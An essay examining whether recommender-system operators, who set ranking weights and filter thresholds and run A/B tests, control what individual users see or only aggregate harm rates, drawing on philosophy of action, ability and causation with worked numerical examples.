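# Control over aggregate metrics and control over individual outcomes in algorithmic systems

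## What operators set, what they measure and what each user sees

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos, songs or products to show a person, usually without that person having searched for anything. Each user gets a different selection, and the company cannot inspect the selections one by one. It therefore sets general objectives, rules and thresholds, and judges the results by numbers computed over many users, such as average minutes of use or the share of views that went to content that breaks the rules. Chatbot companies work in much the same way. They train the model and write its standing instructions, the model generates each reply, and staff track how often replies go wrong.

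The operator, meaning the company or people who set the objectives, rules and thresholds, can often move an aggregate metric (a number computed over many users' results) quite precisely. But usually nobody at the company chose or even knows of the individual outcome, meaning what one named user sees or reads on one occasion. Whether an operator that can halve the rate of harmful views controls the harms that still occur depends largely on how one describes the thing under control.

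### From a pool of posts to one person's feed

Most commercial feeds follow one general design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), co-written by staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes it. The social network X (2026) has also published code for its "For You" feed, so readers can follow a real system step by step.

1. The operator writes rules about what may appear at all. Paid raters label examples, engineers train classifiers (models that sort items into categories) on those labels, and the classifiers pick out new posts for removal or for a lower place.
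2. A fast, rough search cuts a pool of up to billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X has two main sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers, which a model finds by converting the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and looking for close matches. Engineers chose the sources. Which strangers' posts turn up for a given user depends on the model.
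3. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. The operator wrote the filters, and users fill in part of them through their own blocks and mutes.
4. For every remaining candidate, a model estimates how probable it is that this user will like it, reply, repost it, linger on it, mute its author, report it and so on, fifteen actions in all in the version of May 2026. Nobody at X writes these probabilities. A neural network computes them from the user's past behaviour.
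5. Software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products, so that a post's score is Σ weight × P(action). The weights are the operator's. Unwelcome actions, such as muting and reporting, have negative ones.
6. Some fixed adjustments follow; a second or third post by the same author loses score, for example. The software then sorts the posts, takes the top ones, and runs a last filter for deleted posts, spam and violent material.

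People's choices are easiest to see in the weights. On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it uses, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press article (Antipov, 2026), lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. X's developers explained the next day that the report weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, correcting readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score at all.

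Suppose a model scores one post for two users, counting only likes, replies and reports. It estimates that Ana has a 0.10 probability of liking the post, 0.02 of replying and 0.0001 of reporting it, so her score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 − 234 × 0.0001, or about 0.127. For Ben it estimates 0.04, 0.002 and 0.0005, and his score is 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.117, or about −0.087. The operator set the weights used for both users but did not choose either score. The post may appear first in Ana's feed and never appear in Ben's.

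The weights also change over time. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an observer who reads each release of the code, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by about the end of November. It changed four times, and the first two changes were exactly ten per cent each, which suggests that someone was adjusting it by hand. Operators can also choose a metric and let software set the weights. Stray and colleagues describe one such technique, Bayesian optimisation, which runs experiments automatically and searches for the weights that do best on the chosen metric.

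An outsider who read all of this code still could not tell what Ana will see tomorrow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains why for the ranking code that the company, then called Twitter, released in 2023. That code contains no direct instruction for ordering tweets, because models learn the order from records of users' past engagement. The release included neither the models nor the records. X has since added the code that trains and serves its model, but the data it provides for outsiders to experiment on is synthetic.

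### Engagement, prevalence and the A/B test

Operators measure engagement more than anything else. Stray and colleagues define it as a set of behaviours, such as likes, watch time and purchases, that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that someone thinks correlate with value to the user, the platform or others. Under this definition engagement may not match value, which is one reason why operators also run surveys and pay human raters. An engagement metric is a number computed from such behaviour over many people, for instance average minutes per user per day. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, observe that most recommender systems have engagement as their main objective. The ranking uses a prediction of engagement for one user and one post, while the operator's charts show an average over all users.

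The harm rate, or prevalence, is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Because it counts views, one rule-breaking video with a million views raises it far more than a thousand that hardly anyone opened.

Suppose a feed has a million users who each see 100 items a day, for a total of 100 million views. Of these, 100,000 are views of items that break the rules, a prevalence of 0.1%. A classifier scores each item on how likely it is to break the rules, and a filter removes items that score above 0.9. When the operator lowers this threshold to 0.8, rule-breaking views fall to 50,000 a day and prevalence falls to 0.05%. (These are true counts, with no measurement error.) Users still see 100 items each, so each user's ranking determines which items fill the gaps. The stricter filter probably also removes some items that break no rule. The engineer who changed the threshold did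 not choose which individual views to remove or keep.

Before making such a change for everyone, an operator will usually run an A/B test. *From Data to Decisions* (2024) gives the standard procedure: state the objective and the expected effect, make the change for a test group but not for a control group, run the test for a period fixed in advance, and compare the chosen metric between the groups. In the example, the operator might draw two groups of 100,000 users at random, each with 10 million views a day. About 10,000 of those views break the rules in the control group and about 5,000 in the test group. Because the groups were drawn at random, the operator can attribute the difference to the threshold change. *Bridging Systems* (2023) treats A/B testing as a separate level of optimisation from machine learning. The model optimises the signals in its training objective, while the tests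 help staff decide which design changes to adopt.

*PinRec* (2025) describes a test at Pinterest of a model that proposes candidates for the home feed. Engineers ran five groups, each with a different setting for how much weight the model gave to each kind of response, such as saving a picture or clicking on it. They left the later ranking stages unchanged. They then compared saves, clicks, time spent and "fulfilled sessions" (visits in which the user took at least one action), and carried forward the setting that did best on fulfilled sessions.

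A change that improves one metric can lower another. Stray and colleagues report that teams then negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss, and that they often set a numeric guardrail afterwards to limit how far anyone's later changes may lower the improved metric.

All of this steering works on totals and averages. Stray and colleagues say that most ranking algorithms consider only the user's immediate response, so product teams manage slower outcomes, such as whether people keep their subscriptions, by watching the figures and adjusting the algorithm. Human management, they write, "will always optimize against aggregated outcomes", whereas an algorithm can personalise and so might serve subgroups and individuals better. The "always" is practitioners' judgement, with no study behind it, and a team could look at a single account if it had a reason to. But the claim seems accurate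 for routine work. Nobody is going to read through 100 million views a day, so ordinarily only the software deals with users one at a time.

### Under which description?

"The operator halved the harm rate" and "the operator kept a certain video out of Ana's feed" may describe the same change of threshold. Philosophers of action commonly treat such cases as a single action that a person can do knowingly or intentionally under one description but not another. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) points out that a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing oak, or that the plank belongs to Smith. In Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He flips the switch intentionally but does not intentionally alert the prowler, though he moved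 his hand only once.

Davidson attached a fairly strict condition to this, which Di Nucci (2013) sets out in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. An action is intentional under a description only if its cause is a suitable pair of mental states: a favourable attitude to actions with some property, and a belief that this action, under that description, has the property. Someone who wants the room lit and believes that *turning on the light* will do it has a reason for turning on the light. Without some belief about the switch, that desire and belief don't give them a reason for *flipping the switch*, so described. Similarly, the engineer wants fewer rule-breaking views and believes that lowering the threshold will bring that about, so lowering the threshold can be intentional. The engineer has no belief about Ana, so "keeping the video from Ana" fails the condition.

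A person can intend a result without controlling it. Davidson also imagined a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. The man wanted the death and his shot caused it. We hesitate to say that he killed his enemy intentionally, and Di Nucci thinks this is because nobody can control a herd of wild pigs. He takes such cases to suggest that there is no action without control.

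John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), distinguish guidance control from regulative control. A person has guidance control when she acts from her own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons, whether or not she could have done otherwise. For example, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls, where the instructor would have steered right if she had tried anything else. She has guidance control because she turned of her own accord and the instructor did nothing, although the car would have gone right in any case. Regulative control is guidance control together with the power to bring about a different outcome. The same driver has it when she turns right in an ordinary car with no instructor, because she could have turned left.

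Harry Frankfurt had already used "guidance" in 1978 in a different sense, to mean a readiness to step in. In his example, a driver coasts downhill, satisfied with the speed and direction, and never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance because the driver is prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively.

In the feed with a million users, at least these descriptions of what happened are in play:

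- This item to this user. At 8.15 on Tuesday, Ana's feed contains a video of a beating that breaks the rules.
- This user's week. Ana sees 700 items in a week. The average user meets 0.7 rule-breaking items in that time before the change and 0.35 after it, while Ana's own number may be 0 or 40.
- A group's exposure. Suppose 50,000 of the users are under 18, and 20,000 of the daily rule-breaking views are theirs. That is 0.4% of what they see. If the new threshold happened to spare only adults, this figure would stay at 0.4%.
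- The overall rate, 0.1% before and 0.05% after.

The comparison with the light switch is imperfect because flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one act under two names, whereas the overall rate is a sum over 100 million separate views. But the operator's one act, changing 0.9 to 0.8, can still be truly described at each of these levels. It halved the rate and, if the video of the beating scored 0.85 and would otherwise have reached Ana, it also kept that video from her.

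So we have to ask under which of these descriptions the operator controls what happens, and whether it has guidance control or regulative control. An A/B test can show that the operator is able to change the overall rate. Views differ on whether that is enough to say that the operator controls what its users see.

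## The case that controlling an aggregate is control

In 1976 the British philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that, with a pack of cards, he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black. He could not pick out a red card on request, and he could not pick out a black one either. (The cards presumably lie face down.) He had a similar case about darts. A player may be quite sure of hitting the board and yet not at all sure of obeying the command "Hit the top half" or the command "Hit the bottom half". Mandelkern (2024), in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*, quotes both passages and sets out the inference that they seem to break:

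- Premise: I can bring it about that p or q.
- Conclusion: I can bring it about that p, or I can bring it about that q.

Let p be "I pick a red card" and q be "I pick a black card". The premise is true and both halves of the conclusion are false.

The inference looks safe because it holds for ordinary possibility. Logicians usually read "possibly p" as "p is true in at least one of the relevant possible situations". If the card is red or black in some possible situation, it has one of those colours in that situation, so that colour is possible. Kenny concluded that ability is different from this kind of possibility, and he attributed the difference to skill and luck. He could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed and was right half the time. Each time he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly without being able to spell it.

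An operator that lowers its removal threshold is in much the same position as Kenny with his cards. If the rule-breaking views in the example feed fall on users at random, about 95,000 of the million users see at least one rule-breaking item on a normal day at the old threshold of 0.9, and about 49,000 at the new one of 0.8. So the change is practically certain to spare someone. The inference would then run:

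- Premise: the operator can bring it about that Ana escapes, or Ben escapes, or some other user escapes.
- Conclusion: the operator can bring it about that Ana escapes, or it can bring it about that Ben escapes, and so on through the list of users.

If only the threshold can be adjusted, the premise is true but the conclusion is false. Any one rule-breaking view has an even chance of surviving the change, the same chance Kenny had of getting "seize" right.

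The view that controlling an aggregate is control starts from the fact that people control what they do under some descriptions and not others. A darts player can control whether her dart hits the board without controlling which half it hits or which fibres it parts. If lacking control under the finer description meant lacking it under the coarser one, she would not control whether she hits the board. Hardly anyone would control anything, since almost any action has some finer description that the agent cannot settle. Fusco (2020), in *Agential Free Choice*, draws from Kenny the lesson that agency is inexact, and that a person can be able to ensure an outcome without being able to ensure any of its more specific versions.

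On this view, the harm rate is one of the coarser outcomes. A defender of the view can accept that nobody chose Ana's feed. But anyone who argues that the operator lacks control of the rate because it lacks control of Ana's feed needs a reason that would not also imply that darts players lack control over whether a dart hits the board because they do not control exactly where it lands.

### Whether ability really breaks the rule

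Philosophers of language still disagree about what Kenny's cases prove. *Multi-modal and conditional views* (Mandelkern, 2024) explains Mark Brown's 1988 reply, which says that I can bring something about if some action is open to me and that action would guarantee the result. Drawing any card guarantees red or black, but no action guarantees red. Each part of this analysis obeys ordinary logic, so Kenny's cases show only that "can" is more complicated than "possibly". The analysis also fits the operator, because lowering the threshold almost guarantees a much smaller total but guarantees nothing about Ana.

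Brown's analysis has a problem with "can't". A good darts player often hits the bullseye, but nothing she can do guarantees it. On Brown's reading, "she can't hit the bullseye" is therefore true, though most people would hesitate to say that. Mandelkern adds a card game in which drawing a club wins. No action guarantees a club, but "I can't win" sounds wrong before the draw. "The operator can't spare Ana" sounds wrong in the same way, since a lower threshold may well spare her.

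Willer, in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, notices that Kenny's inference fails only for agents. Mary can hit the board, yet it may be false that she can hit the top half and false that she can hit the bottom half. But nobody would say that the dart can hit the board but can't hit either half. He argues that an action is available to an agent only if she understands well enough how to achieve the result. I can easily pick a raffle ticket, but I can't just pick a winning one. Similarly, in a feed, the new filter can keep a bad video from Ana in the way the dart can hit the top half, but the engineer who set the filter can't, in the way Mary can't.

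Knowledge also matters in another way. Fusco borrows the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's example of Cyril, who can recite the numerals "three, one, four, one" and so on, but does not know the digits of π. We naturally want to deny that Cyril can recite the first ten digits of π, even though he would make the same sounds. Schwarz distinguishes "effective" from "transparent" readings of "can" and agrees that Kenny's puzzle involves the transparent ones, which (roughly) require the agent to know which act would bring about the result. Any threshold below 0.85 would have kept the video of the beating from Ana, and the operator was free to choose one. So in something like the effective sense, the operator could have spared her that video, just as Cyril could have recited the digits of π.

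According to Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, saying that someone is able to do something presupposes that, if it happens, some state of theirs, such as an intention to throw, is causally sufficient for it in the background circumstances. This presupposition fails for a player like Mary, so "she is able to hit the top half" is neither true nor false. Santorio supports the idea with a fair lottery. If Ava holds a ticket, "Ava is able to win" and "Ava is unable to win" both sound wrong. It seems we would talk about the operator and Ana the same way. The account also has a practical advantage for companies because it doesn't require an agent. We can say that steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons without crediting it with intentions.

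Finally, one can keep the inference and explain away the discomfort. On an old analysis, "she can do it" means "if she tried, she would succeed". Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals adds that for every supposition there is exactly one nearest possible situation in which it is true. In the nearest situation in which she draws a card, the card is either red or black. So "she can draw a red card or she can draw a black card" is true on this account, although nobody can say which half makes it true. Mandelkern thinks that this, together with some theory of vagueness, explains fairly well why people have mixed feelings about such sentences. Fusco is less comfortable with it. It would be strange for someone to announce that they can flip a fair coin so that it lands heads or can flip it so that it lands tails, and then have no idea which when asked.

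These writers all accept the premise of Kenny's inference but dispute its conclusion. On each of their accounts, Mary can hit the board, and by the same reasoning the operator can cut the total. They disagree about whether the operator can spare Ana. If Kenny is right, an operator who can only move a threshold has no ability to spare any named user. If Stalnaker's theory is right, the operator can spare certain particular people, though nobody can identify them beforehand.

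### The coin that nobody tossed

A similar puzzle arose in the debate over free will, and it bears on an excuse that operators might want to make. Peter van Inwagen had argued that if the past and the laws of nature settle everything, then nobody has a choice about anything. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, restates the machinery. Write N p for "p is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". Van Inwagen used two rules:

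- Rule α: if p is necessarily true, then N p.
- Rule β: from N p and N(if p then q), infer N q.

Together they entail a principle of agglomeration, which lets us infer N(p and q) from N p and N q. "If p, then if q, then p and q" is a logical truth, so by α nobody has a choice about it. Since N p, rule β gives N(if q, then p and q). Since N q, applying β again gives N(p and q).

Thomas McKay and David Johnson produced a counterexample in 1996. Suppose I could have tossed a coin but didn't. Let p be "the coin does not fall heads" and q be "the coin does not fall tails". Both are true. I could not have made the coin fall heads, so N p, and I could not have made it fall tails, so N q. But I could have made "p and q" false by tossing it, so agglomeration fails. Agglomeration follows from α and β together, and hardly anyone doubts α, so β must be invalid.

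Suppose an operator leaves its threshold at 0.9, and on a certain day 95,000 users see at least one rule-breaking item. Perhaps it can truthfully say of each user that it could not have ensured that this user saw none. But it can't say that it had no choice about whether all 95,000 saw one, because lowering the threshold would almost certainly have kept some of them from seeing any.

Some philosophers doubt that the coin example is a counterexample to β. Merlussi (2022), in *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)*, argues that it depends on a particular interpretation of "no choice about" and on rejecting conditional excluded middle, the principle that, for any supposition, a given result either would have followed or would not have. If the principle is true, then either the coin would have fallen heads if I had tossed it, or it would have fallen tails. Suppose it would have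 fallen heads. Then I could have done something that would have made p false, so N p was never true. Merlussi shows that β is valid on Stalnaker's theory, which includes the principle.

Van Inwagen later changed the test. On his new definition (quoted by Hausmann), a truth is "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to act in such a way that it *might* have been false. If I had tossed the coin, it might have fallen heads, and it might have fallen tails. So neither p nor q is untouchable, and the counterexample fails.

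Neither reply weakens the operator's control over the total, and both give it more control over individual outcomes. If there is a fact about whom a lower threshold would have spared, then the operator had the power to spare those people. If "might" is enough, it had some choice about every exposure that a lower threshold might have prevented. The "might" test is very generous, though, since it implies that anyone who could have bought a lottery ticket had a choice about not winning the lottery.

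The stricter test, which depends on what *would* have happened, is also too generous. In *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, Waldrop (2022) imagines Sally, who could toss a fair coin. If she has no control over heads before the toss, tossing the coin doesn't give her any. But most logics of conditionals accept a rule that makes "if she tossed, it would land heads" true whenever she tosses and the coin lands heads. Under that rule, the test implies that she had control over heads merely because heads came up. Waldrop concludes that we must give up either the rule or the test. Likewise, if the operator lowered the threshold and Ana happened to have a clean day, the test would imply that the operator had control over her day. To distinguish control from luck, we need to know what would happen over many attempts.

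### Bill's darts and the daily count

In *The Contours of Control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd measures how much control an agent has by varying the circumstances and counting how often the agent succeeds. He describes Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie intended a home run and his swing produced one, but he would almost always have missed if the ball had come in one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or if his muscles had been slightly more tired.

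In his definition, for a given intention and a chosen level of closeness to it, an agent's degree of control is its rate of success at reaching that level. We measure the rate over a large, well-selected set of circumstances in which the agent has the intention and tries to carry it out. A set is well selected, roughly, if it yields an interesting measure, which a set of two cases would not. Suppose Bill throws at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His control at those three levels is 0.11, 0.46 and 0.82.

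Shepherd doubts that Bill has a total amount of control. On Shepherd's view, Bill's control is always relative to a particular intention, how closely the result must match it, and a range of circumstances, and everyday talk about who has "more control" refers loosely to such measurements. This helps the defender of aggregate control. If every claim about control needs a goal and a margin of error to have a definite meaning, then "the operator controls the daily count to within a thousand views" is as legitimate as any other claim about control.

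Suppose each of the 100 million daily views has the same small probability of breaking the rules, independently of the others. With n views and probability p, the daily count of violations has an average of np and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √(np(1 − p)). At the old threshold, p is 0.001, so the average is 100,000 and the standard deviation is about 316. At the new threshold, p is 0.0005, so the average is 50,000 and the standard deviation is about 224. The drop of 50,000 is more than a hundred times either standard deviation. If the operator aims for 50,000, the count will be within 100 of the target on about 35% of days, within 500 on about 97%, and within 1,000 on practically every day.

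Assuming that views are independent overstates the operator's control, because real views come in clumps. Suppose every rule-breaking video reaches exactly 1,000 people, so that a normal day has about 100 such videos before the change and 50 after it. The standard deviation of the daily total is then about 10,000 views before the change and 7,000 after. The operator still moves the average by the same amount, but it can no longer promise a daily total within 500 views of that average.

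The change does much less for a single user. Ana's chance of seeing at least one item that breaks the rules among the 100 in her daily feed falls from 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, at the old threshold to 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, at the new one. The operator has roughly halved her risk, and if all users are alike, it controls that risk as precisely as it controls the total. But it can't determine on which days she will see such an item.

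Dwight makes half of his free throws. On Shepherd's principle, if he makes one and misses the next, and nothing relevant differs in how he threw them, the difference is noise, and he exercised no more control in the one he made. The threshold was 0.8 on both days, so the operator likewise exercised no more control on Ana's clean Tuesday than on her bad Wednesday.

In *Control*, Kearns defines control partly by probability, so that an agent controls a state of affairs to a given degree if the agent's favourable attitudes, such as an intention, cause it in the normal way and make it probable to that degree. Kearns also uses a tightrope walker to illustrate three respects in which control over an *object* can vary. The walker produces his walk reliably (effectiveness), makes fine movements (fineness), and controls many facts about his body and the rope (extent).

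The distinction helps with feeds because people who argue about whether an operator "controls its feed" may have different aspects of control in mind. The operator in the example is very effective at producing its target total. Its control over that total is also quite fine, since a day with 51,000 rule-breaking views would stand out from the usual 50,000. But the extent of its control is small, because the threshold settles one number, and perhaps a few subtotals, out of 100 million facts about who saw what. A critic thinking of extent and a defender thinking of effectiveness could both be right.

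### A clean day that was likely anyway

Shepherd's measure gives an odd result for Ana. Suppose the operator wants her to have a clean day and can only adjust the threshold. It lowers the threshold, and she has a clean day 95 times in 100. On a plain reading of the definition, the operator has control to degree 0.95 over whether Ana has a clean day, which is more control than Bill has over landing within five inches.

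But Ana already had clean days about 90 times in 100 before anyone touched the threshold. Most of the 0.95 comes from the fact that rule-breaking items are rare. Bill never raises this problem, because darts do not fly into bullseyes when nobody throws them, so his success rate without trying is zero. Here are some ways of taking the starting point into account:

| Goal | Success rate after trying | Success rate without trying | Gain | Share of failures prevented |
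|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill hits the bullseye | 11% | 0% | 11 points | 11% |
| Fewer than 60,000 rule-breaking views today | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 100 points | almost all |
| Ana has a clean day | 95.1% | 90.5% | 4.6 points | 49% |
| Ana has a clean week | 70.5% | 49.6% | about 21 points | 41% |

The figures for Ana depend heavily on the measure. An operator's press office would presumably quote 95%, and a critic 4.6 points. A third person could fairly say that the change prevented about half of the bad days Ana would have had. The figures for the total hardly change from one measure to another. So the claim to control the aggregate is robust, while a claim to control Ana's day based on a 95% success rate mostly reflects the base rate.

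Kenny's argument supports adding the comparison. The President of the United States, he wrote, has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not the power to bring it about that either Moscow is destroyed or it is not. Nobody can bring about something that will be true whatever they do. Mandelkern finds this convincing for "can bring it about that", though not clearly for plain "can". At 90%, a clean day for Ana is not as certain as a logical truth, but it is already likely. Kearns lists as an open question how we should understand the idea that agents *make* states of affairs probable, and an answer surely has to account for how probable those states of affairs already were. An agent who raises a probability from 90% to 95% leaves the outcome very probable, but most of that probability was there before the agent acted.

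Simply comparing an outcome with what would have happened if the controller had done nothing can also mislead. This test would imply that Fischer and Ravizza's learner driver has no control, but she has guidance control even though the car would have turned right without her. Similarly, a platform's filter still causes a video's removal when a human moderator would have removed it a minute later.

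It may be better to ask how often the agent's attempt *causes* the success. Just before his formal definition, Shepherd says that successes are exercises of the agent's causal powers. On that reading, the learner's turn counts because her hands turned the wheel. Most of Ana's clean days do not count as successes of the lower threshold, because no item was heading her way for it to stop. Without a moderator or other backup, about 4.6 days in 100 do count, the same as the gain in the table. So Shepherd's account probably needs no amendment, as long as the success rate includes only successes that the attempt caused. For most purposes, the easiest way to ensure this is to compare the result with doing nothing, and an A/B test provides that comparison for the total.

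The length of time matters as well. Over a year Ana sees 36,500 items. On the same assumptions, about 36 of them break the rules at the old threshold and about 18 at the new one, with standard deviations of about 6 and 4. If we could repeatedly run her year both ways, she would see fewer of these items at the lower threshold roughly 99 times out of 100. Her year is also an aggregate, so the operator controls it fairly well even though it does not control what she sees on a given day. This assumes that Ana is like everyone else, which we have little reason to expect with a personalised feed.

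### The thermostat

A thermostat is a familiar example of control over an aggregate. A sitting room holds about 10²⁷ molecules of air. At 20 °C a nitrogen molecule moves at about 470 metres a second on average, but individual speeds typically differ from the average by around 40%, and collisions change each one billions of times a second. Turning the thermostat up from 17 to 20 °C raises the average speed by about half of one per cent, which is too little to notice by following a single molecule. It would still be strange to deny that you had controlled the temperature because you had not chosen the speed of any molecule.

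The example shows that controlling a whole does not always require controlling its parts one by one. Mathematicians have proved that in some systems a common input can steer the average even though it cannot put every member in a chosen state. Some philosophers hold that a temperature or a rate has no effects beyond those of the individual motions or views that make it up, and the example does not settle that dispute.

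The thermostat also illustrates what Shepherd calls wide control. An agent has narrow control if it succeeds while outside circumstances stay fixed, and wide control if it succeeds while they vary. Shepherd contrasts an amateur darts player who plays well in his own pub, with his own darts, with a professional who plays well anywhere. Similarly, a heater that runs at constant power keeps the room at 20 °C only until someone opens a window, whereas a thermostat measures the drop in temperature and turns the heat up. An operator that sets its threshold to 0.8 and never adjusts it has narrow control of the harm rate. If a new kind of violent video spreads and the classifier scores it too low, the rate rises. An operator that measures the rate every day and adjusts the threshold in response has something closer to wide control.

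Such an operator also guides the rate in Frankfurt's sense, since it stands ready to step in if the rate goes wrong. It does not guide Ana's feed in this sense, because a threshold that responds to the overall rate will not move when her own count goes up. This would not matter for the air in a room, where people feel only the average and don't mind which molecules are fast, but each of the 50,000 rule-breaking views that remain is something a particular person saw.

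## The case that controlling an aggregate is not enough

The argument that moving a rate falls short of control can start from the harmful views that remain. The harm rate is only a count of those views, so what each user sees fully determines it. This may suggest that whatever selects the individual items has the real control, and that the operator's chart only records the result.

### Does the rate do any work of its own?

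The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument, known as the exclusion argument, against the view that mental properties cause things and depend entirely on the brain but are not identical with any property of it. List notes in *Causation and causal explanation* that exclusion arguments also arise for social systems, with individuals in the place of neurons. The harm rate is a similar case. It *supervenes* on the views, meaning that it can't differ unless some view differs. A huge number of patterns of views also share one rate. For example, the number of ways to place 50,000 rule-breaking views among 100 million has about 187,000 digits.

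Suppose one rule-breaking view in fifty leads to a complaint, and the operator's staff can answer 1,500 complaints a day. At the old threshold 2,000 complaints arrive each day and a backlog builds, while at the new one 1,000 arrive and the staff keep up. We would naturally say that they keep up because the rate is low. In *The "Supervenience Argument"*, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reconstruct Kim's reasoning line by line, and a version for the help desk would be as follows.

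1. Suppose that the low rate causes the staff to keep up.
2. The rate supervenes on today's exact pattern of views, but is not identical with it, since other patterns would give the same rate.
3. Whatever is sufficient for a cause is also a cause of its effect. So the exact pattern causes the staff to keep up.
4. An event has only one sufficient cause at a given time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot.
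5. The rate and the pattern are not independent in the way the two shots are, because the pattern brings the rate with it. So this is not overdetermination.
6. The pattern is therefore the only cause, and the low rate does nothing.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri accept that Kim's stated premises look plausible, but they find an unstated premise about what makes two events distinct, which they think begs the question. The argument needs two rival events. If the rate's being low and the pattern's occurring are one event under two descriptions, like Davidson's flipping of the switch and turning on of the light, then there are no rival events.

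The exclusion argument also threatens much more than rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, it endangers any property that lower-level physical properties can realise in several ways. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using the argument in court. Physicists don't know whether matter has a bottom level. If it has none, the lawyer argues, each level loses its causal power to the level below without end, so nothing causes anything. Cancer then never causes death, and the company owes no damages. Block argues that something must be wrong with a principle that makes the lawyer's case depend on an open question in physics.

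A critic of aggregate control runs into this problem much sooner than the tobacco lawyer does. Ana's view of the beating is made up of pixels, light and signals in her optic nerve, and slightly different signals would have given her the same view. If the rate has no effects because the pattern of views already accounts for them, then Ana's view has no effects either, because the signals account for those. The argument therefore can't show that individual outcomes are the real causes, as the critic wanted.

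Kim anticipated this problem and exempted what he called micro-based properties, which a whole has because its parts have certain properties and stand in certain relations. He held that these properties are identical with the arrangement of the parts, so they do not compete with it as causes. A harm rate seems to be one of them. But Block replies that the same property can be made up in different ways, as diamond and glass are both rigid despite their very different structures. Kim's usual response is to split such a property into several. For the harm rate, that would mean a separate "0.05%" property for every pattern of views. An operator that reported 0.05% on Monday and again on Tuesday would have reported two different properties, which seems hard to accept.

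Even if the exclusion argument worked, I think it wouldn't apply to the operator, because the operator's change to the threshold comes before both the rate and the pattern and doesn't compete with either.

Kim's exclusion argument would deny that the rate affects the help desk, but not that the operator affects the rate. Kim's view even favors the operator, because he held that one can cause a supervening property only by causing what it supervenes on. An operator that causes the rate to fall therefore also causes the particular pattern of views, including Ana's. Lei Zhong, another philosopher in this dispute, denies this. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, illustrates Zhong's position with a button that makes a machine place some red patch in front of a pigeon, without settling the shade. On Zhong's account, pressing the button causes a red patch to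 appear but not a scarlet one. An operator with a threshold is in the same position, because it gets its 50,000 but the threshold alone does not settle which 50,000.

### Causes of the right size

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies reply to Kim with an account of causation in which causes make a difference to their effects. F makes a difference to G when G is present in every relevantly similar situation with F and absent in every relevantly similar situation without F.

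Suppose a drug cures every patient who takes at least 150 mg and nobody who takes less. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers because the dose was at least 150 mg. The explanation "the dose was above 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg cures nobody. The explanation "the dose was exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have worked.

List and Menzies's main example involves an aggregate, the average firing rate of neurons. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded these averages in monkeys and used them to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average. Kim's principle implies that the exact firing pattern caused the reach and the monkey's intention did not. List and Menzies think the intention was the cause and the exact pattern was not, because if that pattern had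 not occurred, a slightly different one would have realised the same intention and the monkey would still have reached. They call this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. It happens when the effect would still occur after small changes in how the higher-level cause is realised.

On their account, the operator's low rate did make the difference at the help desk. The staff would still have kept up with a slightly different set of 50,000 views, so the exact pattern did not matter. But the rate fails the first condition of the same test when the effect is something that happens to Ana. On plenty of days with a rate of 0.05% she sees nothing bad, so the rate cannot be what upset her at 8.15 on Tuesday. The threshold may well pass, because whether the video of the beating reached her depended on which side of 0.85 it stood. So the rate can cause effects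 that don't depend on who saw what, but not harm to a named person.

McDonnell objects that List and Menzies make too many ordinary statements false. "Socrates' drinking hemlock caused him to die" fails their second condition if another poison would have taken the hemlock's place. Similarly, Suzy breaks a window with a rock, but Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window, but it made no difference, so on their account the cause was only "a child's throw". The same applies to the filter that acts a minute before a human moderator would have. McDonnell concludes that a close fit between cause and effect improves an explanation but isn't required for causation. If so, the low rate would still be the best explanation of the quiet help desk, which is probably all an operator needs, but the example would no longer refute Kim.

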